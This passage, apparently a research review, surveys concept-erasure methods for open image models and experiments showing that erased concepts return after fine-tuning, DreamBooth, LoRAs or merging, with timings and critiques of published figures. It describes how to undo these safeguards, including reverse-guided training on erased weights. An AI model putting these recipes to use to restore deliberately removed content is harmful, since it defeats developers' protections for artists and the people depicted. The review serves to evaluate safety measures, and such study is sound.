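# Relearning erased concepts in open image models through fine-tuning, LoRAs and model merging

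## How image models are erased, fine-tuned and merged

Concept erasure edits a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. The concept may be a painter's style, a kind of object, a person's likeness or a category of content such as nudity. Developers use it to avoid removing the unwanted images from the training data and retraining the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that one such retraining run, for Stable Diffusion 2.0, took 150,000 GPU-hours, whereas some erasure edits take less than a minute.

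The model before the edit is the original model, and the same model afterwards is the erased model. Subtract the weights of the first (the numbers that training adjusts) from those of the second, and the remainder is the erasure update:

$$\Delta W_{\text{erase}} = W_{\text{erased}} - W_{\text{original}}$$

If the developer then publishes the erased model with open weights, anyone can download, run and change it. Users of open image models routinely train them further on their own pictures, attach small add-on files, or average them with other models. After such changes, an erased concept often comes back, sometimes for people who never wanted it.

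### From noise to picture

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. During training, the developer adds random noise to a picture and trains a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy picture. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) applied this procedure to a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels, which sharply reduced the computation needed. Stable Diffusion follows their design. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kim and Qi (2025) divide Stable Diffusion into an autoencoder, which compresses pictures and restores them; a denoising network called a U-Net; and a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists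 of numbers (embeddings). The text encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

The training loss is the average squared error of the noise prediction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $z$ is the compressed picture, $t$ the noise level, $\epsilon$ the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture, $c$ the embedding of the prompt and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$. Much of the training that removes a concept, and nearly all of the training that restores one, minimises this loss or a close variant.

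The prompt enters through cross-attention layers, which sit at many points inside the U-Net. Each layer computes

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \qquad K = W_K\,c, \qquad V = W_V\,c, \qquad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ is the layer's current description of the picture and $d$ is a scaling constant. Every patch of the picture supplies a query $Q$, and every word supplies a key $K$ and a value $V$. Where a query matches a key, the layer mixes that word's value into that patch. With the prompt "a golf ball on grass", the patches where the ball is forming should respond strongly to "golf ball". Within these layers only two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, act directly on the text, and several erasure methods do all their work there.

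A second mechanism makes the prompt count for more. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the label at random during training, so that one network could predict noise both with and without it. At generation the program computes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + \alpha\,[\,\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}}\,], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

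Here $\epsilon_{\text{with}}$ is short for $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)$, and $\epsilon_{\text{without}}$ for $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$, the same network's prediction without the prompt. The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt moves the picture. A larger $\alpha$ moves the picture further in that direction, and the resulting images fit the prompt better but vary less.

*Concept Score Relearning* (2026) describes a field that now spans U-Nets and newer transformer models such as FLUX, and warns that a relearning strategy built for one family may not work on another. *EraseAnything++* (2026) extends erasure to video and to transformers trained by flow matching, a related method in which the network predicts the direction from noise towards picture. The best-known erasure methods, though, were first developed on Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

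### Three ways to erase a concept

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, uses the original model's own knowledge of a concept against it. The aim is to make each picture $x$ less probable in proportion to how strongly it shows the concept $c$:

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

with $\theta^*$ the original weights, $\theta$ the new ones and $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns $P(c\,|\,x)$ into a ratio of $P(x\,|\,c)$ to $P(x)$, and a diffusion model's noise predictions can stand in for the gradients of the logarithms of these probabilities. The outcome is a target for training:

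$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\,]$$

One way to erase a concept is to train the model with the guidance formula's sign reversed. At each training step, the model being edited produces a partly denoised picture from the prompt "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that picture twice, once with the prompt and once without. The reversed formula combines these predictions into a target, and training moves the edited model's own prediction towards it. After training, the prompt steers generation away from Van Gogh's style. The procedure needs only the concept's name, not training pictures.

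The effect of ESD erasure depends on which weights the developer trains. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers and removes a painter's style when the prompt names the painter. ESD-u trains the other layers, which help produce a car even when the prompt doesn't contain the word "car". Its effect is global, and erasing Van Gogh this way also removed traits of his style from other artists' pictures. Although ESD-x leaves every weight outside cross-attention unchanged, the ESD paper claimed that the method in general "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

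Unified Concept Editing (UCE) involves no gradient training at all. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat $W_K$ and $W_V$ as look-up tables and rewrite chosen entries. The developer lists a set $E$ of concepts to erase, gives each concept $c_i$ a replacement $c_i^*$ (for Van Gogh it might be simply "art"), and lists a set $P$ of concepts to keep. The new matrix is the one that minimises

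$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P}\|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

The first sum makes the erased words produce the output of their replacements, and the second holds everything on the keep list in place. As an ordinary least-squares problem it has an exact solution, which a computer finds in one calculation:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

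More recent work, such as *Empty SPACE* (2026), includes a third term in the objective that helps preservation and guarantees that the inverse exists. With or without this term, the edit changes the values retrieved for certain words but not the layers that turn those values into visual features such as brushstrokes or dimpled white spheres. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) similarly concludes that current methods in general mostly disrupt the match between text and image and do not fully remove the concept.

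In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) combined a closed-form edit with training, partly because text encoders mix information between words, so a phrase leaves traces in the words around it. When the researchers replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. MACE first makes a least-squares edit much like UCE's, but applies it to the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, for example, the other words receive the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had mentioned the sky. The method then trains one LoRA, a small add-on to the weights, for each concept. This training lowers the attention between the concept's own words and the region of the picture where the object appears. A final least-squares step fuses the LoRAs into a single set of weights, because plain weighted addition made them interfere with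 one another. Lu and colleagues erased up to 100 concepts together with this method. It needs a separate training run for each concept, and *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that it does not apply to autoregressive generators, which lack the denoising steps MACE relies on.

Four other methods recur in the experiments. SalUn, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), changes only the weights that most influence the concept, as measured by gradients. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents EraseDiff, which treats erasure as a constraint and preserves quality on the remaining data as far as that constraint allows. Kim and Qi describe SPM as adding a lightweight one-dimensional adapter that developers can move between models. Receler also uses adapters and is designed to make the erasure harder to undo.

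### What users do to a model after release

Full fine-tuning, the simplest way to change a model, continues training with the same loss on a new, much smaller set of pictures and can update every weight. The result is a second full-size model.

DreamBooth is a form of fine-tuning for very small sets. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) designed it to teach a model one particular subject, such as somebody's dog, from three to five photographs. The user pairs each photograph with a prompt made of a rare string of characters and a class noun, "a [V] dog", and the string comes to stand for that dog. Training on so few pictures has a side effect, which the paper calls language drift. The model gradually forgets how to draw other dogs. A second loss term counters this, and in the form that suits Stable Diffusion, as Liu and Zhang (2025) give it in *Erased or Dormant?*, the whole loss is

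$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_{\text{subject}}, t)\|_2^2\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(z'_{t}, c_{\text{class}}, t)\|_2^2\big]$$

The first term covers the user's photographs, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, covers pictures of the general class ("a dog") that the model generated before fine-tuning began. Ruiz and colleagues wrote the loss for Imagen, a Google model that predicts the clean picture, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts the noise. Training took them about five minutes on a single data-centre GPU. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that generating the class pictures in advance slows the process, and that even with the second term, pictures of ordinary class members still get worse on some datasets.

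LoRA makes the change itself small. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) developed it for language models, on the hypothesis that the update a model needs for a new task has a simple structure. They freeze a weight matrix $W_0$ of size $d \times k$ and learn only an addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}, \quad r \ll \min(d, k)$$

$B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. The addition has $r(d+k)$ trainable numbers, compared with $dk$ in the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a dimension of 4,096 and a rank $r$ of 8 as examples. With those sizes, a square layer has 16,777,216 weights and its LoRA has 65,536, which is 1/256 as many.

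A user can keep $BA$ as a separate file or add it permanently to $W_0$. Because the file is so small, people share LoRAs without the underlying model, and *ZipLoRA* (2023) describes them as plug-and-play modules that users commonly combine by a weighted sum. A LoRA can be added to any model whose matrices have the same dimensions, not only the one it was trained on. This includes an erased model that kept the original's architecture.

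Merging needs no training whatever. The user takes several models of identical shape and averages them, weight by weight:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = \sum_i k_i W_i, \qquad \sum_i k_i = 1$$

*Diffusion Soup* (Biggs, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) explains why averaging weights works even though a network's output is not a linear function of them. Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay close to it, and for small enough changes in the weights, the output is approximately linear in the change. Averaging the weights therefore has roughly the same effect as averaging the models' predictions. *ScoreFusion* (2024) calls checkpoint merging common in the online Stable Diffusion community, and *Ensembling Diffusion Models via Adaptive Feature Aggregation* (2024) describes users setting the merging coefficients by hand, either once for the whole U-Net or separately for each block.

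The algebra has a direct bearing on erasure. Suppose a user gives an erased model the share $k$ in a merge and fills the rest with models that descend from the unerased original. Then

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{original}} + k\,\Delta W_{\text{erase}} + \sum_i k_i\,\Delta W_i$$

where $\Delta W_i$ is what each of the other models learned for itself. At a half share, half of the erasure update survives. Whether half an update still suppresses a golf ball is a matter for experiment.

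### Relearning and resurgence

Developers put safety measures into the weights partly because an erased model has no separate safety component that users can switch off. The first public Stable Diffusion came with a checker that replaced any image it flagged as unsafe with a black one. The checker was separate code that ran after the model had finished, so anyone running the model on their own computer could leave it out. They could also leave out a prompt filter or any steering that the program applies during generation. Such measures hold only where the developer runs the model and users reach it through a website or an interface.

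Its weights remain editable, however. After Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, recovered erased concepts with specially optimised prompts and no training, other researchers turned to the weights. Liu and Zhang give a formal reason to look there. What an erasure method typically enforces is

$$p_\theta(x \in \mathcal{X}_{\text{target}} \mid c) = 0 \quad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C}_{\text{target}}$$

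that is, no picture of the concept in response to a listed set of prompts. The condition is silent about other prompts, and equally silent about a model with weights $\theta + \delta$, a short distance away. Fine-tuning, a LoRA and a merge all produce exactly such a neighbour.

A user who wants an erased concept back, such as golf balls, might fine-tune the model on pictures of it. If the model then draws golf balls again, this is relearning. Liu and Zhang studied this case, with DreamBooth and with an ESD target whose sign they had flipped back to positive. Golf balls can also return when a user fine-tunes the model for another purpose, perhaps to improve how it draws furniture. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) named this concept resurgence in *Unstable Unlearning*. In their experiments, they erased a concept and then fine-tuned the model on other concepts chosen at random from the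 same domain. This "unrelated" training is still closer to the erased concept than a random photograph would be, because a model with an erased object is trained on other objects, and one with an erased character on other characters.

The literature does not use these terms consistently, and Suriyakumar and colleagues themselves write that harmless fine-tuning can cause a model to "relearn". The distinction is useful because relearning and resurgence call for different defences. To prevent relearning, a method has to withstand training data full of the concept it removed, whereas to prevent resurgence it only has to withstand data without that concept. With resurgence, however, users may not know that anything has changed and so have no reason to check.

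### Measuring whether a concept is gone

Most experiments report a detection rate, the share of generated images in which a classifier finds the erased concept. Pham and colleagues generated 500 images of each of ten objects and counted how often a standard image classifier ranked the correct object first. For golf balls, the rate fell from 96.2% with the original model to 0.0% after ESD. A detection rate is meaningful only when compared with the original model's rate. For cassette players, the rate fell from 6.4% to 0.2%, but the classifier rarely recognised them even in the original model's images, so the low rate after ESD is little evidence of what the edit did.

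Rates from different tasks are not comparable either. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed a different measure for each kind of concept: a face classifier for celebrities, a vision-language model answering questions about fictional characters, a classifier for unsafe content, and CLIP for objects. Artistic style is even harder to classify, and to test it Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues asked people to rate how closely a picture resembled an artist's real work.

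The other common measure is the CLIP score, which compares CLIP's embedding of the picture with its embedding of the prompt. On ordinary prompts, it checks whether erasure has damaged the rest of the model. On prompts that name the erased concept, a low score suggests that the concept is absent. However, the score can stay nearly level while the pictures change a good deal. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues used UCE to erase growing numbers of artists and scored the results on everyday prompts. The CLIP score was 31.32 for the original model, 31.22 after 50 erasures and 30.08 after 100. LPIPS, which measures the visible difference between the original and edited models' pictures for the same prompt and starting noise, rose from 0.05 after one erasure to 0.30 after 100. The CLIP score fell sharply only at 500 erasures, to 21.06. Because a picture can change and still match its prompt about as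 well as before, a partial return of an erased style might barely affect the CLIP score.

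## Experiments that deliberately retrain erased concepts

The most direct way to test an erasure is to retrain the erased model on the lost concept and compare how often the concept appears in its images before and after. In the experiments that timed it, this retraining took two to seven minutes on a single graphics card. How fully the concept came back is harder to say, because it varied with the erasure method, the kind of retraining and the concept, and because some of the published figures are unreliable when examined closely.

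### Ten objects, two ways back

Liu and Zhang erased ten object classes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with UCE. The classes came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and included golf balls, parachutes and the tench, a freshwater fish. The researchers then tried to restore each class in two ways.

The first was ordinary DreamBooth training on a small set of pictures of the object. The second, which they call ESD-Attack, runs the ESD recipe backwards. It trains the erased model towards the target

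$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\,[\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)\,]$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy picture, $c$ is a prompt for the erased object ("a photo of a church"), $c^*$ a prompt for something broader ("a photo of a building"), $\varnothing$ the empty prompt and $\gamma$ a positive strength. ESD subtracts the bracketed term, and the reverse-guided version adds it.

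An ImageNet classifier then classified the pictures. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, for five of the ten objects and its average over all ten, from the first version of Liu and Zhang's paper.

| | Original | After ESD | ESD, then reverse-guided | ESD, then DreamBooth | After UCE | UCE, then reverse-guided | UCE, then DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 93.25 | 0.00 | 95.25 | 33.75 | 68.50 | 90.50 | 15.00 |
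| Chain saw | 77.25 | 0.00 | 78.25 | 54.25 | 0.00 | 43.00 | 98.50 |
| French horn | 99.75 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 76.50 | 2.50 | 99.25 | 81.00 |
| Tench | 68.00 | 0.00 | 71.95 | 19.75 | 0.00 | 4.50 | 29.50 |
| Cassette player | 6.75 | 0.00 | 9.75 | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.75 | 9.00 |
| Average of ten | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

ESD erased concepts almost completely, cutting average accuracy from 74.88% to 0.48%, but reverse-guided training raised it to 76.68%, slightly above where it started. Retraining with DreamBooth instead raised it only to 46.98%. UCE's erasure was weaker, leaving accuracy at 11.24%, and DreamBooth raised it to 58.25%, more than reverse-guided training did (48.80%).

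Liu and Zhang interpret this as a weakness specific to UCE, whose small edits leave it especially vulnerable to DreamBooth. The results for individual objects support that only weakly. After DreamBooth, the UCE models scored higher than the ESD models on six objects, lower on three and the same on one, and most of the gap comes from chain saws, churches and garbage trucks. It is clear, though, that UCE models relearn erased concepts when someone deliberately trains them to, even though they hold up comparatively well under harmless fine-tuning.

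The averages also obscure cases where retraining barely worked. After reverse-guided training, the UCE model reached only 4.5% on tench, compared with 68% for the original model. Liu and Zhang stopped every run after a fixed number of steps, so the low figure may mean that tench was hard to restore or only that the training was too short.

### What the retraining cost

Liu and Zhang timed three restorations of the cassette player with each method on an RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card. DreamBooth averaged about 245 seconds and reverse-guided training about 369. The cassette player was an odd choice because its original score was only 6.75%, which left almost nothing to restore. The timings should still apply to the other nine objects, because training length didn't depend on the object.

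Reverse-guided training took longer despite running for fewer steps, probably because each step needs several extra predictions to build the target.

Erasing a concept often takes longer than restoring it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, timed fourteen methods for removing the parachute from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD took 3.45 hours, and AdvUnlearn, which uses adversarial training, took more than 53 hours. They used V100s, an older data-centre card, so these times aren't strictly comparable with the retraining times. Even so, a developer may spend hours on an edit that a user can reverse in minutes. Two methods were faster than retraining. UCE's closed-form edit took 1.4 seconds, and FMN, a quick form of fine-tuning, took 53 seconds, though FMN left the parachute visible in more than half of the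 pictures.

### Weak points in the study

Several of Liu and Zhang's results need care. The smallest problem is an error in their text, which gives the UCE average after reverse-guided training as 59.03%, while their table gives 48.80%. The table's ten rows average 48.80%, so that is the figure to use.

A more serious doubt is whether the reverse-guided target comes from the original model or the erased one. The formula uses the symbol $\theta$, and Liu and Zhang write $\theta'$ for an erased model, which suggests that the original model supplies the predictions. Elsewhere, however, they describe the method as drawing on noise-prediction signals "within the erased models". If the erased model can relearn golf balls from its own predictions, it must still contain the knowledge, whereas training it on the original model's predictions only copies that model's knowledge.

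The mathematics of ESD favours copying. A model that has learned the ESD target well responds to "golf ball" by moving away from golf balls. Its own version of the bracket is therefore roughly

$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t, \varnothing, t) \approx -\eta\,[\,\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, \varnothing, t)\,]$$

with $\eta$ the strength of the erasure. Adding a positive multiple of this would push the pictures further from golf balls. It is hard to see how such a target could lift accuracy from 0% to 95.25%. UCE leads to much the same place, since its edited word points towards the replacement concept and carries little about the erased one. The original model was probably the teacher, then, although the paper leaves room for the other reading.

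The golf ball also gave a strange result under DreamBooth. UCE had barely erased it, leaving 68.5% accuracy, but DreamBooth training on golf balls then lowered accuracy to 15%. DreamBooth's second loss term, which trains the model on its own earlier pictures of the general class, may explain the drop. A UCE model asked for "a ball" might draw many balls that aren't golf balls, and this term would then train it to draw more of them. DreamBooth may instead have tied the new pictures to its rare string of characters and not to the words "golf ball", in which case the result would depend on which of the two the test prompts used. Neither explanation has been tested. Without the golf ball, the UCE average would be 4.9% after erasure and 63.1% after DreamBooth, so this one object noticeably changes the size of the recovery.

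The results for painting styles are the least reliable part of the study. Liu and Zhang erased the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio, and measured each by the CLIP similarity between the pictures and a description such as "a Van Gogh-style painting". ESD lowered the average similarity from 0.219 to 0.093. After erasure, reverse-guided training raised it to 0.217, while DreamBooth raised it to 0.666, with Rembrandt at 0.870 and Caravaggio at 0.971. Liu and Zhang interpret this as evidence that DreamBooth restored some styles beyond their original strength.

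Scores like these are well outside the range that CLIP normally gives for a picture and its caption. Li and colleagues multiply the same similarity by 100. They measured 25.75 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 on everyday captions and 31.54 on prompts for five painters, or about 0.26 and 0.32 on Liu and Zhang's scale. The low scores look wrong as well. Liu and Zhang report 0.044 for Rembrandt after ESD, but in Li and colleagues' tests, a model so badly damaged by erasure that it could no longer draw ordinary subjects still scored about 0.14. Liu and Zhang may have scaled the scores differently, or in some cases compared pictures with other pictures instead of captions.

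The reported scores are also inconsistent. The five original scores in the UCE style table average 0.211, not the printed 0.245, and Picasso scores 0.296 in one table and 0.249 in the other for what should be the same unedited model. Every style score fell after erasure and rose after retraining, so the direction of the changes is still informative, but their size is not. The 0.666 average therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence that DreamBooth improves on the original.

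### Van Gogh by LoRA

Li and colleagues restored a style with a LoRA, which leaves the erased model's own weights unchanged. Their paper introduces CeFlune, an erasure method that retrains only the layers whose activity during denoising differs most clearly between a prompt for the concept and an empty prompt. To test how well erasure withstood retraining, they took Stable Diffusion 1.4 models from which six methods (ESD, SPM, UCE, AdvUnlearn, ConceptPrune and CeFlune) had removed Van Gogh's style, froze each model and trained a small LoRA on top.

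The original model generated the training pictures, 2,000 images in Van Gogh's style from 200 prompts. Each LoRA trained for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it trained on at most 100 of them.

Li and colleagues report an erasure rate, the share of pictures in which a classifier does not find the concept. Unlike with a detection rate, a lower number means that the concept appears more often. CeFlune's erasure rate fell from 99% to 6.5% after 50 steps and to 0% after 100, when the classifier found Van Gogh's style in every picture. ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune ended between 1.5% and 18.5%, while AdvUnlearn fell from 92% to 72.5%.

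Some of these erasures were weak before any LoRA was applied. UCE started with an erasure rate of just 43.5% and SPM with 53.5%, so the classifier already found Van Gogh in about half of their pictures, and the LoRA removed what was left of the erasure. The collapses of CeFlune and ESD (which began at 90%) are much better evidence of the effect of retraining.

The classification test was also lenient, counting a picture as a Van Gogh if his name was among the classifier's ten most likely artists out of 129. A stricter observer might have found the returned style less complete. But under the same test, 99% of CeFlune's pictures had counted as free of the style before the LoRA, so leniency alone can't explain the change.

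A developer can't assume that an erasure that resists hostile prompts will also withstand fine-tuning. Li and colleagues also attacked nine kinds of erased model without changing any weights, by searching for prompts, input pictures or starting noise that would bring a concept out. Across five such attacks and six concepts, CeFlune failed least often, in 23.69% of attempts on average, compared with 30.05% for AdvUnlearn and 61.43% for UCE. Yet 100 steps of training completely undid CeFlune's erasure of Van Gogh.

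AdvUnlearn is the only method in the group that resisted relearning, and the design of the experiment probably helped it. Liu and Zhang class it among the methods that act on the text encoder. Li and colleagues attached their LoRA only to the attention layers of the U-Net, so the text encoder stayed as AdvUnlearn had left it, and the LoRA had to learn Van Gogh from whatever the encoder still passed on. They did not train the text encoder itself or go past 100 steps. The 72.5% result shows that AdvUnlearn is a real obstacle for someone who applies an ordinary U-Net LoRA, but it is much weaker evidence about a determined user who can change the whole model.

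Erasing Van Gogh with AdvUnlearn also made the model worse at imitating other painters. For five of them, the classifier failed to recognize the intended style in 27.2% of pictures, compared with 6.2% for the original model.

Li and colleagues suggest that the easy return of Van Gogh's style may be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes. For example, a developer who had removed a living artist's style and later obtained a licence could restore it with a small file, without changing the rest of the model. This argument is reasonable if the developer keeps control of the weights. Once the weights are public, though, one person can train such a file and anyone can use it.

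### Flux, newer models and the number of pictures

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The main exception is *Concept Score Relearning*, which applied one method to that model and to FLUX.1-dev, a much larger transformer. The method explicitly uses the original model, from before the erasure, as the teacher. This model generates images of the concept, the program adds noise to them, and the model predicts how to remove the noise, once with the concept's name and once without it. The guidance formula amplifies the difference between the two predictions, and the erased model trains to match the result.

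One retraining run took about 2.4 minutes for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes for FLUX on an A100 data-centre GPU. Finding a single adversarial prompt took up to 52 minutes. Retraining is therefore faster for anyone who has the weights, and one run covers every later prompt.

For painting styles, the study used the same 129-artist classifier as Li and colleagues but counted only the top three guesses, so its rates aren't comparable with theirs. The figures below are detection rates in per cent, before and after retraining. EraseAnything is an erasure method designed for FLUX.

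| Model and erasure method | Van Gogh | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 4 → 36 | 6 → 84 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, EraseAnything | 12 → 76 | 16 → 96 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ConceptPrune | 12 → 34 | 26 → 76 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ESD | 0 → 12 | 12 → 44 |
| FLUX.1-dev, EraseAnything | 2 → 36 | 12 → 90 |
| FLUX.1-dev, ConceptPrune | 14 → 18 | 10 → 86 |

Picasso's style returned strongly in almost every case. Van Gogh's returned only partly on FLUX, averaging 22% across the three erasure methods. With 50 prompts per artist, the rise from 14% to 18% is a difference of two images.

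The style results include no rate for the original models, so it is unclear whether FLUX resists relearning or whether 22% is most of what it could do before erasure. Li and colleagues give a reason to suspect the latter. With their more lenient test, the classifier detected Van Gogh's style in every picture from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 but in only 67.5% of those from the original Stable Diffusion 3. Their prompts favoured the older model, since they kept only prompts on which it had reliably produced the style. Still, this classifier may be less likely to recognise Van Gogh's style in pictures from newer models, even before erasure.

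Objects and other entities, which the study scored with CLIP, returned to similar levels on both architectures. After ESD, detection rose from 1% to 56% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 10% to 51% on FLUX. After EraseAnything, it rose from 28% to 68% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and from 16% to 69% on FLUX. Relationships between things were harder to restore, ending between 38% and 52%.

The study also compared its method with ReFLUX, an earlier relearning attack written specifically for FLUX. Detection rates strongly favoured the new method. For Picasso on FLUX after ESD, the erased model's detection rate was 12%, which fell to 6% with ReFLUX and rose to 44% with the new method. Twenty volunteers who compared pictures side by side saw much less difference, rating the return of the concept at 4.62 out of 5 for the new method and 4.52 for ReFLUX, averaged over several kinds of concept, none of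 them sexual. Either the volunteers' twenty comparisons were unusually favourable to ReFLUX, or the classifiers are stricter than people and the detection rates understate how much people would recognise.

There is almost no evidence for other recent models. Li and colleagues applied CeFlune to Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, but ran the LoRA experiment only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The gap exists partly because many erasure methods don't yet work on the newer designs, which leaves little to restore. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) points out that these methods assume a network that predicts noise, whereas FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use flow matching and process text differently. UCE, for instance, was written to edit cross-attention layers, which these models lack, so it has to edit the layers where the text first enters.

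In Li and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, UCE barely raised the average erasure rate over six concepts, from 31.42% to 35.08%. ESD removed Van Gogh entirely, but the CLIP score on everyday captions dropped from 25.37 to 14.54, so it had also damaged much of the rest of the model. A relearning test on either model would reveal very little.

The number of pictures needed for relearning has had even less attention. In describing their set-up, Liu and Zhang call their DreamBooth set small but don't give a count, and Li and colleagues used the same 2,000 pictures throughout. *Concept Score Relearning* varied the number, but only for a sensitive concept. Broadly, a single picture was enough to bring the concept back partially, and pictures of unrelated things worked much less well than pictures of the concept. The original model also supplied the training targets, so this result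 doesn't show how much of the concept someone without that model could recover from one photograph.

### What cheap retraining can show

Most of these results depend on access to the original model, which limits how far they apply. The original produced the pictures for Li and colleagues' LoRAs, was the teacher in *Concept Score Relearning*, and was probably the teacher for Liu and Zhang's reverse-guided models. Anyone who can run the original has no need to repair the erased copy, so relearning matters most when the developer has kept the original private. The closest evidence for that case is the DreamBooth result, which requires only pictures of the concept. DreamBooth recovered roughly 63% to 78% of the original accuracy (46.98% and 58.25% against 74.88%), while reverse-guided training achieved near-complete recovery after ESD. Higher recovery with DreamBooth is probably possible, since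 Liu and Zhang say that they kept their attacks deliberately simple and did not tune them for the best result, and a patient user could train for longer on more pictures.

This is enough evidence about the time and hardware relearning requires for developers to act on. A developer who hopes erasure will keep a concept out of a public model has to plan for users who can bring much of it back in minutes, on hardware that many of them already own.

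Liu and Zhang also conclude that ESD and UCE suppress a concept but leave the model's ability to generate it largely intact. Retraining alone can't establish this, because DreamBooth is designed to teach a model things it has never seen. Ruiz and colleagues needed about five minutes to teach a model a particular dog, so retraining an erased object in four minutes is consistent with either recovering the concept or learning it afresh. None of these experiments ran the same training on a model that had never learned the concept. Some results point to fresh learning. The UCE model's chain saws scored 98.5% after DreamBooth, compared with 77.25% for the original model, and the extra accuracy must have come from the new pictures.

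*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tests erased models without retraining them, to distinguish between two possible effects of erasure. The edit might interfere with how a prompt guides the picture, leaving the model able to draw the concept, or it might make the concept less likely to appear under any prompt, perhaps to the point of removing it. To tell these apart, the study gives the erased model part of a picture as context, alters the course of the denoising, steers generation with a separate classifier, and examines what the model draws in place of the missing concept. Because its weights stay fixed, the model cannot relearn the concept during the test, although a partial picture or a classifier can still supply some of the missing information.

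## What relearning speed can prove about forgetting

If an erased model learns to draw golf balls much faster than a similar model that was never trained on them, the erasure must have left something useful behind. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus applied the same reasoning to his own memory in *On Memory* (1885). He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited until he had forgotten them, and timed himself learning them again. He treated the time he saved as a measure of what he had retained. After a month, he still saved about a fifth of the original effort.

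Ebbinghaus could compare his relearning with his first learning. No such record exists for an image model, because it learned concepts such as golf balls along with everything else, and nobody counted the training steps that went into each one. The comparison therefore needs a second model as a control, one never trained on the concept. It has the same architecture and training as the original, except that the developer removed every picture of the concept from the data first.

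### Counting the steps

Concept erasure is part of the wider field of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model. Researchers in this field have long reported "relearn time", the number of passes through the data that an unlearned model needs to regain its old accuracy. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) rates this measure as easy to understand but weak as an evaluation. A relearn time of three passes is hard to interpret on its own, because a model never trained on the class might also need three.

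Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, supplied the missing comparison with what they called the Anamnesis Index (anamnesis is Greek for recollection):

$$\text{AIN} = \frac{rt(M_u, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}{rt(M_s, M_{\text{orig}}, \alpha)}$$

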